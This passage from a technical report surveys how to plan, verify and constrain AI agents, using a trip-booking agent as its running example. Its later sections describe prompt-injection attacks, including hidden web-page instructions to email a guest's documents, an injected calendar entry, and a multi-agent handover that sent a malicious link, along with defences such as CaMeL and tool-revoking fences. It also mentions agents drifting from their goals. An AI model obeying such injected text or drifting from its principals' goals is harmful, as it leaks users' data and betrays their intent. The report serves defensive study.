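- The **preconditions** are what must be true before it starts.
- The **expected result** is what should be true afterwards, in a form that something other than the executor can check.
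- The **dependencies** are the earlier steps whose results it uses.
- The **permitted side effects** are the changes it may make outside the agent, such as payments and emails.
- The **stopping condition** is when the executor should end the step, whether or not it has worked.

The first two steps of the trip might read as follows:

```
STEP 1: BOOK THE FLIGHT
Action:             buy a return ticket to Lisbon, out on Tuesday,
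                    back on Friday evening
Needs:              nothing
Preconditions:      the fare is €600 or less; the flight out lands by 17:00;
                    a suitable room is still on sale for those nights
Expected result:    an airline confirmation with the right name, dates and price
Permitted effects:  one card payment of up to €600; one confirmation email
Stop when:          the confirmation arrives, a precondition fails,
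                    or a payment ends without a clear result

STEP 2: BOOK THE HOTEL
Action:             reserve a room for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday nights
Needs:              1 (dates of arrival and departure)
Preconditions:      step 1 is confirmed; the room costs €450 or less in total,
                    allows free cancellation and is within 30 minutes of the venue
Expected result:    a hotel confirmation whose nights match the flight
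Permitted effects:  one card charge or hold of up to €450; one confirmation email
Stop when:          the confirmation arrives, or three hotels turn out to be full
```

The cancellable hotel booking would normally come first, but the agent can't choose the nights until it has chosen a flight. Step 1 therefore checks that a room is still available before the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket. It also stops if the payment result is unclear, because retrying might buy a second ticket. In step 2, the expected result compares the hotel's dates with the flight's, since a confirmation for the wrong week would also have a valid booking number. The harness can enforce the permitted effects as limits while the agent runs.

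### How large a step should be

A step that is too coarse leaves the planning to the executor. "Arrange the travel" has no single expected result, and if it fails, the plan doesn't show whether the flight or the hotel was the problem. A step can also be too fine, relying on details the planner hasn't seen. "Click the blue button under the photo" fails if the site has moved the button, even if the room is still available.

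*Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with a simulation in which agents advance 100 units through a series of subgoals, with four moves for each. A plan with two subgoals is too coarse for an agent that moves 4 to 8 units at a time, because it can't cover 50 units in four moves. With 20 subgoals, each is only 5 units away, which is less than the shortest move of an agent that covers 6 to 14 units at a time, and a small error remains at every stage. The best number of subgoals therefore differed between agents. By the same logic, a plan that suits one model may be too coarse for a cheaper one used as its replacement executor.

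Experiments with trained agents don't always show this pattern. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (2026) found a U-shaped relation between instruction detail and the performance of simulated embodied agents, which suggests that intermediate detail gave the worst results. The paper's explanation is that coarse instructions were easy to predict from the scene, so the agents learned to act on what they saw and neglected the language. An agent that scores well with coarse steps may therefore be ignoring its plan.

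The size of a step can change during a task. *Adaptive Skill Granularity for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a hybrid mode in which a coding agent can start with a coarse action and switch to basic tools after a visible failure. The Lisbon agent could likewise call a single "book hotel" function first and work through the hotel's website only if that function fails.

### Training a planner on plans that worked

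To choose steps of the right size, a planner needs to know how the websites work. In *PLAN-AND-ACT*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a planner this through training. They could collect trajectories of agents completing web tasks, but these didn't include plans. When they asked a strong model to write plans from the task alone, the plans often didn't match how the sites worked, so they derived each plan from the actions in a trajectory instead.

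A model first generated tasks similar to those in a training set, an agent attempted them, and another model kept only the runs it judged successful. GPT-4o then read each run, wrote a plan that would lead to those actions, and assigned the actions to the plan's steps. Every step therefore corresponded to something an agent had done.

The method produced few plans, because a typical run of eight actions gives eight training examples for an executor but only one for a planner. Erdogan and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to write another 10,000 pairs of tasks and plans modelled on the existing ones, without running any of them. They then looked at where the planner failed on a separate validation set and generated 5,000 more pairs to address those weaknesses.

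They tested the system on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites that include a map, a forum and a shop. The planner and executor were both versions of Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, and each row from the fourth onwards adds to the one above it.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 37.0 |
| Untrained | 14.2 | 23.6 |
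| Trained on the benchmark's 1,113 examples | 22.4 | 20.6 |
| Plus plans from new trajectories | 24.2 | 30.3 |
| Plus 10,000 generated plans | 27.1 | 39.4 |
| Plus 5,000 targeted plans | 29.6 | 43.6 |
| Plus a new plan after every action | 44.2 | 53.9 |
| Plus written reasoning before each plan and action | not tested | 57.6 |

A trained executor did much worse with a poor plan than with none. Plans from the untrained planner cut its score from 37.0 to 23.6 per cent. Erdogan and colleagues attribute the drop to plans that didn't suit the sites and confused the executor. The trained executor did better with a plan than without one only after the planner was trained on the 10,000 generated plans.

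The final score of 57.6 per cent beat the previous best of 49.1, but not all of the gain comes from planning ahead. A plan written once at the start added 6.7 points to the trained executor's score. Writing a new plan after every action, which is close to working step by step, added another 10.3. The last 3.6 points came with written reasoning, which the agent without a planner didn't have. On WebVoyager, a test that uses live websites, the same method scored 81.4 per cent with another model, QwQ-32B.

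### Plans in prose and in PDDL

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) compares models' plans with human ones for 104 tasks on live websites. Experts had already marked the points that a successful run must pass through. GPT-5-nano turned these points into short plans, which the researchers corrected by hand. GPT-5-nano also wrote its own plans, once in prose and once as PDDL actions, and then judged how well its plans matched the human ones.

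The human plans had 3.0 steps on average, compared with 5.5 for prose and 4.4 for PDDL. In the prose plans, 70.6 per cent of the steps corresponded to a human step, compared with 84.6 per cent in the PDDL plans. The prose plans rarely left anything out, but they split 29.5 per cent of the human steps into smaller ones. One prose plan for finding a winter coat on clearance had eight steps, including which filters to select and what to do if nothing turned up. About two thirds of the splits in prose plans let the executor carry out a step it otherwise could not, but splitting a step that was already compact could make it harder.

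Writing in PDDL helped here, but it did not prove that the plan would work. The model first wrote its list of actions and then a domain file with their preconditions and effects. The prompt for that file told it to choose preconditions that made the plan consistent. Because the model wrote the test to fit the plan, passing it is no evidence about how the website works.

Even with human plans, GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4 per cent of the tasks, because it often failed to turn a sound step into the right clicks. After a failed attempt, the model could revise its plan once, using what it had seen. The revised prose plans resembled the human plans less than the original ones did, with 65.0 per cent of steps matching. In the PDDL plans, the share of matching steps stayed the same, but the share of human steps left out rose from 2.2 to 14.5 per cent. Yet the agent completed substantially more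 subgoals and more tasks with the revised plans.

Aghzal and colleagues conclude that plans written after exploration are easier to carry out. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of exploration from the benefit of a second attempt. Some steps may also be missing only because the prompt told a model that kept its old plan to list just the steps still to do. The gain also depended on the executor, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was worst at carrying out steps, improved little. Still, the result is a good reason not to grade a revised plan by how closely it resembles a human one. If a site's menu is broken, a plan that avoids the menu will work better even though it matches the human plan less.

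### Checking the plan before running it

A formal validator is a program that tests a plan against a PDDL description, as described above. Corrêa and colleagues ran a widely used validator, VAL, on every plan in their comparison of language models with conventional planners. A planning system is sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A language model alone guarantees neither, but discarding every plan that VAL rejects makes the combination sound, though not complete.

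*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) presents a general design built on this idea. The model proposes a plan, a set of critics tests it, and their feedback goes into the next prompt. Hard critics check correctness, such as the order of actions, the timing and the budget. Soft critics check style and preferences, and only these may be language models. The feedback can be a bare "try again", a list of every error, or a suggested correction. The loop releases a plan only when every hard critic accepts it, so correctness depends on the critics, not the model. People help to build the critics and clarify the request, but they don't correct each draft.

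For the Lisbon trip, several hard critics would need only a few lines of code each. They could add up the prices, compare the hotel dates with the flight dates, and check that dinner starts after the plane lands.

With VAL as the critic, the loop reached 82 per cent on a block-stacking task within 15 rounds and 70 per cent on a delivery task. It reached only about 10 per cent on a version of block stacking with misleading names, because the model rarely proposed a workable plan. On a travel-planning benchmark, critics raised performance about sixfold, but the best earlier method had reached only 0.7 per cent with GPT-3.5-turbo.

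The paper's premise that language models can't plan is out of date. It rested on results such as GPT-4 producing valid plans about 12 per cent of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has since outscored the best conventional planner. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the 360 tasks with a random string, Gemini still solved 231 of them, down from 245, so it doesn't rely only on familiar words. GPT-5 fell further, from 205 to 152.

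There is still a case for external checks, because even Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the ordinary tasks unsolved, and a model's confidence doesn't prove that a plan is valid. Better models may also use the checks better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) put OpenAI's o1 models in the same kind of loop and found that they seemed to benefit more from a verifier's feedback than earlier models. In some domains, though, a smaller and cheaper model with a verifier did just as well.

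A validator checks a plan only against the description of the world it is given. If the domain file leaves out the budget, VAL will approve a plan with a €1,000 room. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning. These errors are easy to miss because a translation can be grammatical and still wrong. In tests on 711 problems reported in *PDDLCoder* (2026), earlier methods in which a model wrote the formal description solved at most 45.3 per cent, while models that wrote plans directly solved up to 74.5 per cent. PDDLCoder, an agent that writes PDDL, did better than both, so a formal description can be worth the effort if the agent gets it right.

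Many faults in a plan, such as relying on a search tool that is unlikely to find the answer, are hard to state as formal rules. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model criticize each draft plan for likely failures before the agent acted on it. To keep the criticism from becoming speculative, they gave the critic a short list of common planning errors. They compiled the list by running an agent three times on each of a set of practice questions and having a model compare the successes with the failures. They then pruned it by hand to three errors: not checking an answer against every condition in the task, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading a source too superficially.

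PreFlect raised GPT-4.1's score on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and other tools, from 46.1 to 58.2 per cent, or about 20 more correct answers. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.3 to 59.4 per cent. With GPT-4.1, the cost rose by 18 per cent. The system could also replan during the run, with the critic reviewing each new plan. GPT-4.1 scored 50.3 per cent without the list of errors and 51.5 per cent without replanning, so most of the gain required both.

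One question was about a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 failed steps, the agent planned to retrieve an archived image of the page. The critic objected that the browsing tool couldn't fetch images. The revised plan was to read the archived page's source instead, which led to the answer.

The critic reported serious errors in 74 per cent of the plans it reviewed. Wang and colleagues infer from this that most plans were flawed, but an overcautious critic would also produce a high figure. Kambhampati and colleagues would call this a soft critic, which can improve a plan but can't guarantee it. A model's rating of a plan predicts success only weakly. The critic can still flag possible problems that checks on prices or dates would miss. In the Lisbon plan, for example, it might point out that no step includes checking whether the client is free on Tuesday.

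## Approving the plan and blocking actions outside it

The Lisbon plan is written, but the agent hasn't carried out any of it, so the researcher can still approve it or change it if it's wrong. The harness can also refuse tool calls outside the plan. This helps when the agent departs from a good plan, either by mistake or because someone has hidden instructions in a web page it reads.

### Plan modes and editable plans

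Several coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent studies a codebase and proposes changes without making them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's agent can read files and run shell commands to explore in this mode, but the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Once the agent presents a plan, the user can let it proceed under automatic review, choose to approve each edit, send the plan back with comments, or rewrite the plan in a text editor. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a similar mode for Google's coding agent, which can read and search the code and asks about the user's goals before it proposes a strategy. For Codex, OpenAI suggests a general read-only setting to users who want to plan without making changes.

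Agents for other kinds of work also use editable plans. Google's Gemini Deep Research lets the user revise its research plan before it starts searching. Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a 2025 research prototype for web tasks, lets the user add, delete and rewrite steps, and asks for approval again before sensitive actions.

Approving a plan doesn't necessarily limit the agent to it. In Claude Code, approval changes the session's permission mode, which then determines which actions run without asking the user. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions and blocks those that go beyond the user's request or appear to follow hostile content. Since September 2026, interactive sessions have started in auto mode by default. Codex always asks before calling a connected app's tool labelled "destructive", but this protects the user only if the tool's maker labelled it correctly.

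A plan mode also doesn't securely contain an agent. In *Claude Code Modes Compared*, Aleinikov (2026) points out that Claude Code's plan mode blocks file edits, but by default the reviewing model determines which shell commands may run during planning. If the user has made it possible to bypass permissions in a terminal session, the harness doesn't enforce the edit block. Aleinikov recommends a sandbox enforced by the operating system, because a rule against a command can miss the same command written another way. The Lisbon agent needs limits on payments and emails, since those are the actions that could do harm. A harness that blocked only file edits would let it buy the flight while it was still planning.

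### What people do with a plan they can edit

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested whether people improve an agent's work by reviewing it. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo with LangChain's plan-and-execute design and ran in a simulation. Each of 248 participants worked through six tasks. The plans provided were flawed for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair, and correct for setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

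The study assigned participants to four conditions. Some could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan, while others had to accept it. Some could also approve or correct each action during execution, while others had to accept the result. He and colleagues rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether execution gave the right result.

| Planning | Execution | Average plan rating | Correct results (%) |
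|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | 3.8 | 54 |
| Automatic | User involved | 3.8 | 53 |
| User involved | Automatic | 3.6 | 47 |
| User involved | User involved | 3.7 | 56 |

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average, and the overall differences in correct results were not statistically significant. However, editing had opposite effects in different tasks. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the executor performed only one action per step, so it never succeeded with the original plan. When participants could edit the plan, it succeeded 10 to 13 per cent of the time. In the alarm task, which began with a perfect plan, letting participants edit lowered success under automatic execution from 95 to 75 per cent.

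Participants rarely recognised the flawed plans. On tasks that began with a flawed plan, between 3 and 27 per cent of participants reported trust that matched the plan's rating, compared with 75 to 97 per cent on the other tasks. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." The measure is somewhat harsh, because trust counted as misplaced unless the plan had a perfect rating. The credit card plan scored only 3, yet executing it automatically gave the right result 78 per cent of the time, so many of the people who trusted it had reason to.

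Participants who edited plans also reported more mental demand and frustration, and less confidence in the plan, than those who didn't. Even with a perfect plan, 235 of 717 runs ended wrongly, mostly because the executor chose the wrong inputs or failed to produce a valid action. In the Japan task, the agent often picked an itinerary that contradicted the request. Checking actions during execution raised success there from 6 to 23 per cent with an automatic plan.

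The agent was far weaker than those of late 2026, and the participants were judging errands that weren't their own. The Lisbon researcher would be more likely to notice a wrong date. But a better planner also makes fewer errors, so a reviewer has fewer to catch and more chances to spoil a sound plan. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step. "Book the flight" would appear as "pay the airline €600, non-refundable", which is easier to judge than a paragraph of prose. The automatic checks described earlier can handle prices and dates, so the researcher can concentrate on preferences.

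### The argument that plan modes have lost their use

Some developers doubt that the plan is worth reading. Nadeem (2026), in *Plan mode is dead*, draws this conclusion from building Nuanced, a coding application in which the user and the agent agreed on a lasting plan before implementation. Nadeem argues that plan modes gave the agent precise instructions and helped people understand what they were building, but that the instructions are becoming unnecessary because newer models can explore a codebase and make reasonable assumptions on their own.

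Nuanced's users had little interest in its long specifications. Nadeem found the text painful to read, and a guided tour of the important parts only added more text. The process also required users to finish thinking before building anything, although a first attempt often changes what someone wants. Suchman made a similar point about plans four decades earlier.

Nadeem still thinks human understanding matters more than ever, because agents now change software faster than people can inspect it. But Nadeem considers plan mode the wrong tool for achieving that understanding. Aleinikov replies that plan mode is still useful for large restructurings and unfamiliar code, though it is no longer the usual first step.

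One product's failure can't show that plans are useless, and Nuanced's documents may have been too long. The argument is also strongest where work can be undone, as when a programmer discards a bad edit. The researcher can't return the ticket, so here a plan also serves to obtain consent, a purpose missing from Nadeem's list. However capable the model is, someone has to tell it whether the researcher minds staying half an hour from the venue. A short list of the payments and commitments may be enough to get consent, and would spare the researcher from reading all seven steps.

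### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

The harness can use a plan even if no person reads it, particularly to defend against prompt injection. In this attack, someone puts instructions in content the model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Suppose a hotel's page contains an invisible instruction for AI assistants to email the guest's travel documents to another address. The model receives the researcher's request and the hotel's page as text in the same context and may treat both as instructions.

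Developers can train models to ignore injected instructions or use filters to detect them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider these defences useful but unable to guarantee protection. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites work that got past twelve recent defences by adapting attacks to them. Developers can also have a person confirm every sensitive action, but a tired reviewer may approve an unsafe one.

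A step-by-step agent is especially exposed because every observation helps to choose the next action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six designs that restrict what untrusted text can do. In their plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and the harness refuses all others. Asked to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", an assistant with access to email and a calendar would commit to two calls:

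```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient. The model might still propose another email in response, but the harness wouldn't send it. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that outsiders can't change which operations a program performs. The pattern doesn't protect against instructions in the user's own request, such as those in text pasted from a malicious page.

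The Lisbon plan doesn't have this protection. The agent wrote it after searching for flights and hotels, so text from those sites could have influenced the steps. To prevent this, the agent has to write the plan before searching and leave blanks for what it will find, as ReWOO does.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this by having the model write a program. It uses two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python, but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content and extracts values from it, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the hotel, the program might look like this:

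```
page  = read_page(conference_site)
dates = quarantined_model("find the first and last day", page)
rooms = search_hotels("Lisbon", dates)
room  = cheapest(rooms, max_total=450)
book_hotel(room, max_charge=450)
```

Text on the conference page could make the quarantined model return the wrong dates, but it couldn't make the program send an email. The interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy could, for example, stop the agent from sending a passport number to anyone but the airline. CaMeLoT adds rules about the order of actions and checks the program against them before any tool runs.

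According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection, with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found a larger drop in task performance in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They adapted AgentDojo to such systems and ran 949 tasks under attack for each combination of model and defence. They used no data policies, so the results reflect the fixed programs alone.

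Without CaMeL, 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. With CaMeL on every agent, the rates fell to 0.5 and 0.4 per cent. Newer models resisted most of these attacks without CaMeL, with success rates of 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

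The few attacks that got through exploited the handover between agents. In one test, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The main agent pasted the content of a website into its instructions for a messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated all of the instructions as a trusted request, including a hidden order to send someone a malicious link, and added that message to the program it wrote. A plan-and-execute agent could have the same flaw if its planner copies web text into a step for the executor.

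Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each handover into two channels. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instructions, while values from untrusted sources arrive as variables that the program can use but the model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded against any of the five models they tested.

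Fixing the program in advance made the agents less capable. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating the channels lowered success by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. Most failures came from committing to a program before seeing any data. If a result showed that another tool call was necessary, a normal agent could make it, while CaMeL could only follow paths already in the program. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, which the main program used without checking the dates. The Lisbon program above could book the wrong nights in the same way unless it compared the dates before paying.

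### When to take tools away

The harness can also withdraw dangerous tools once the agent reads something untrusted. In 2026, Dongol developed a formal framework called PlanTERS and used it to prove that this prevents leaks under certain conditions.

Requiring that nothing sent to an outsider depend on private data would be too strict. If Alice has told her agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an email with the hidden instruction "send your calendar" would reveal only what a genuine request would have revealed. A hidden instruction that obtained her password reset code would reveal something that no genuine meeting request would.

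Dongol therefore compares the agent *A* with a reference agent *R*, which has the same plan and the same harness but a model that never obeys untrusted text. Let *D*(*A*) be the set of all pairs of private values that an attacker could tell apart by sending content to *A* and observing the messages that come back. The agent is relatively secure if

*D*(*A*) ⊆ *D*(*R*)

In other words, an injection must not let the attacker learn anything that the plan wouldn't have revealed anyway.

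The main theorem is about a fence, a rule in the harness that revokes tools. Any plan is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the fence permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. This holds however the model interprets the untrusted text, provided that each injection triggers only one call and that neither private data nor the harness's responses affect when the model obeys. The theorem also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. Dongol checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle and applied the framework to 25 small example agents.

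An agent has to lose its sending tool before it reads an email that could contain injected instructions. If it loses the tool only after reading the email and then a secret, an injected call can send the secret first. Revoking the tool between the two reads is still too late, because the agent may already have other private data in memory.

This protection can also block actions that a task needs. If reading an email disables sending, the agent can't complete a task that requires a reply. The agent still meets the theorem's standard, because the reference agent is under the same fence and fails too. By that standard, a harness that denied every call would also be relatively secure. Under a strict fence, the Lisbon agent couldn't finish arranging the trip, because it would lose its payment tool as soon as it opened a hotel's page.

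A person can approve an exception, but an approval that covers only the tool can be misused. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply and the harness allows the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message. An injected call can use that permission to send her private data, after which the harness blocks the reply she approved. If she instead approves the exact arguments, the harness sends only the approved text. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn a little, because if the private data happens to be identical to the approved reply, the injected call goes through and the reply arrives one step early.

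Approving "a hotel payment" therefore protects the researcher much less than approving €450 to a named hotel for three particular nights. The theorem covers only leaks, so it doesn't cover an injection that books a worse hotel without revealing anything. It also doesn't cover a search engine run by the attacker, because the attacker could read the query and tailor the reply to it.

### Checking every call

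*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks both the whole plan and each call, mainly to catch the agent's own mistakes. It uses two kinds of rules. A tool contract specifies a tool's preconditions and what must be true of its result. A policy rule applies to a sequence of calls, such as requiring an airline agent to check, before cancelling a reservation, that none of the flights has been flown. A language model drafts the rules from the company's documents, and people then check them and add any that are missing.

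The planner writes a plan with explicit branches, and a program called Dafny tries to prove that it follows the rules. At each state *s* of the plan, the verifier works out a statement Σ(*s*) of everything known so far. If the plan calls tool *a* with arguments *v* when a condition *g* holds, the verifier must prove

Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*<sub>a</sub>(*v*)

where *P*<sub>a</sub> is the tool's precondition. It also checks that the agent can't get stuck, by proving that at least one branch is open at every point. A plan that cancels bookings less than 24 hours old needs another branch for older ones. If a proof fails, the planner receives the reason and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, Soteria uses the plan with the most rules verified.

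A monitor then enforces the rules during execution. Before a call, it tests the tool's precondition and checks whether adding the call to the trajectory would break a policy rule. If so, it blocks the call, and the agent uses a list of the plan's remaining steps to look for another way forward. After a call, the monitor compares the result with the contract. If they don't match, it ends the run, because the proof relied on the tool behaving as described. For the Lisbon agent, the monitor could block a hotel payment that takes the total over €1,500, and end the run if the confirmation shows different nights from those requested.

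By default, the executor can depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rules. A strict mode permits only the actions in the plan. On 207 tasks from three benchmarks, with four models, Soteria broke none of the rules, while the other methods complied in at most 93 per cent of cases. The monitor enforced the same rules that the test measured, so the perfect score isn't surprising. The task success rate is more informative. It was on average 1.7 times that of the best alternative, with gains between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points. Blocking calls can leave an agent unable to continue, so having a verified plan to return to probably helped.

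### Changed arguments and changed plans

Even when the list of calls is fixed, an attacker can still change what those calls contain. In the calendar example, a malicious entry can alter the message to the boss but not who receives it. On the Lisbon trip, a hotel's page could influence which room the agent books, even if the harness permits only one booking.

The plan should therefore fix the sensitive arguments before the agent reads anything untrusted. The researcher's request supplies the budget, and the harness can take email addresses from the researcher's contacts. If a value has to come from a web page, the quarantined model should return something narrow, such as a date or a number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent searching files for invoices. If a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no, a malicious file can do little more than be mistaken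 for an invoice.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies this idea to each field of a tool call. The harness marks fields such as the recipient or the approval status as protected. An untrusted value can enter a protected field only after trusted code has validated it for that field. For example, a file path from an error log may identify the file to edit but can't determine the command to run. Each call also needs a single-use permission, so text on a page can't trigger a second payment.

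For patches, database commands and other content that acts like code, the harness must authorise the exact effect. In a study of 400 coding-agent runs, 231 finished their tasks safely, and no unauthorised field, effect or call was observed. These checks establish that the agent may use a value, but they don't verify that the value is true. A hotel can still lie about its distance from the venue, so the agent should compare the address with a map.

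Replanning is harder to secure. In the loop at the start of the report, the replanner receives the full record, including text from web pages, so an instruction in that text may be able to add a call to the new plan even though it couldn't change the old one. Never replanning would avoid this, but the CaMeL agents often failed because they couldn't respond to what they found.

The planner can make replanning less necessary by including branches for likely alternatives. Untrusted data can then affect which branch the agent takes, but can't create a new one. When the agent does need a new plan, the harness can give the planner a short status, such as "sold out", and a validated price instead of the website's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that when the original CaMeL retried repeatedly, the pattern of refused calls could leak information, and their version doesn't retry.

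The limits the researcher approved should also apply after any revision. The agent could use permitted tools in a different order or choose a cheaper room, but it couldn't add a recipient, gain a tool or raise a payment limit without another approval. The approval request should show the exact change, since the researcher could easily accept a general request to "update the travel plan" without noticing a new payment. None of these studies tested the full combination on an agent that replans, and asking again makes an approved plan harder to change.

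## Getting the agent to follow the plan

The harness can now stop the Lisbon agent from doing things the researcher hasn't approved, but it can't yet make the agent do everything in the plan. For example, a spending limit doesn't stop the agent from skipping the conference registration. The simplest remedy is to put the plan in the model's context and instruct the model to follow it, but this often fails, especially when the plan is long.

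### Why a plan in the context is only advice

A step-by-step executor with a plan in its context still runs its usual loop, which has no step that compares the next action with the plan. The plan is only one piece of text in the context, alongside the web pages and error messages the agent has read.

The plan's influence can also weaken as the history grows. A language model uses earlier text through attention, which gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to one. If all the weights were equal, a plan of *P* tokens followed by *t* tokens of history would receive a share of *P*/(*P* + *t*). For a 300-token plan, that is 30 per cent after 700 tokens of history and 1 per cent after 29,700. This calculation exaggerates the loss, because real models weight tokens unequally and can pick out a relevant line from far back.

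*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how a prompt's influence fades in small Pythia and Qwen models. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the model's internal states. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as *t*<sup>−α</sup>, where *t* is the length of the text and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, ten times as much text cuts the difference to a quarter. Increasing the model's attention to the prompt made it follow instructions better, but it also began to echo them. The texts were only about 2,000 tokens long and were unrelated to the prompts. An agent's history, by contrast, contains actions that its plan led to, which should help preserve the plan's influence.

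The history in an agent's context can also lead it away from the plan. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) links drift over long runs to agents copying patterns in their context. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models running a fictional hedge fund mostly kept to their goal under pressure. But when their context began with a weaker agent's drifting behaviour, they often continued it. Similarly, an agent that has skipped two steps of its plan may be more likely to skip a third.

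Agents seem to stop obeying prohibitions sooner than they stop carrying out required actions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this mainly to diluted attention. It also suggests that each required action a model performs gives it an example to copy, while obeying a prohibition leaves no example. Whatever the cause, a limit such as "don't pay more than €600 for the flight" is safer enforced by the harness than written in the plan.

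A model that seems reliable on each step may seldom finish a long plan as written. *StateGate* (2026) shows that if a model follows each of *m* constraints independently, with a probability of at most *q*, it follows all of them with a probability of at most *q*<sup>*m*</sup>. At 95 per cent per step, an agent would complete a seven-step plan about 70 per cent of the time and a 20-step plan about 36 per cent of the time. This calculation is a simplification because real steps aren't independent. Skipping the flight search, for example, makes several later steps impossible.

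### Repeating the plan

One remedy is to repeat the plan at the end of the context. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes how this works in Manus, a general-purpose agent that makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task. Manus keeps a to-do list in a file and rewrites it as it finishes each item, which puts its goals back in the most recent text. Because the list goes at the end, the cached text before it stays valid.

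An agent that rewrites a 300-token to-do list after each of 50 calls produces 15,000 tokens of output, and the old copies stay in the context unless the harness removes them. *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* says this rewriting wasted about 30 per cent of tokens in early versions of Manus. It recommends that a separate planner write the plan and that the harness insert it only when the agent needs it.

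Repeating a list can also make an agent follow it too rigidly. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), Claude Code originally had a to-do tool, but the model still often lost track of its tasks, so the harness added a reminder every five turns. The reminders led stronger models to stick to the list when they should have changed it. Anthropic replaced the to-do tool with one in which tasks can depend on one another and the model can change or delete them. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Claude Code's standing instructions have since shrunk by 80 per cent, and that lists of prohibitions can make the latest models' work worse.

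In *CP-Agent*, Szeider (2025) measured how a to-do list affects an agent that writes programs to solve puzzles and scheduling problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 40 problems three times with the list and three times without it. On the 20 easy problems, the list nearly tripled token use, from 15,000 to 44,000 per problem, and raised the number of successful runs from 59 to 60 out of 60. On the 20 hard problems, successful runs fell from 52 to 45. The list helped with three hard problems that Haiku had mostly failed, but three others each went from three successes to none. On one of those, a basketball schedule, the agent used 752,000 tokens without the list and only 181,000 with it, so the agent may have stopped too early.

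The agent in that experiment wrote its own list, and nobody checked it. Many of the problems also took only a few rounds of running code, so the agent had little to keep track of. The results are a good argument against adding a list to every task, but they are weaker evidence about using a checked plan for a long task.

A reminder may work better if it comes only when the agent seems to need it. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model that monitors the agent and keeps notes on requirements, failed attempts and unfinished goals. At fixed intervals, this model either inserts a short reminder or does nothing. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6 to 45.9 per cent on command-line tasks and from 55.0 to 61.8 per cent on customer-service tasks. Selective reminders worked better than reminding the agent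 at every interval or showing it all the notes.

When Opus 4.6 was also the agent, it gained only about 2.5 points on each benchmark. Opus may have lost track less often than Sonnet, or part of Sonnet's gain may have come from the help of a stronger model. The watcher also adds model calls, even when it gives no feedback.

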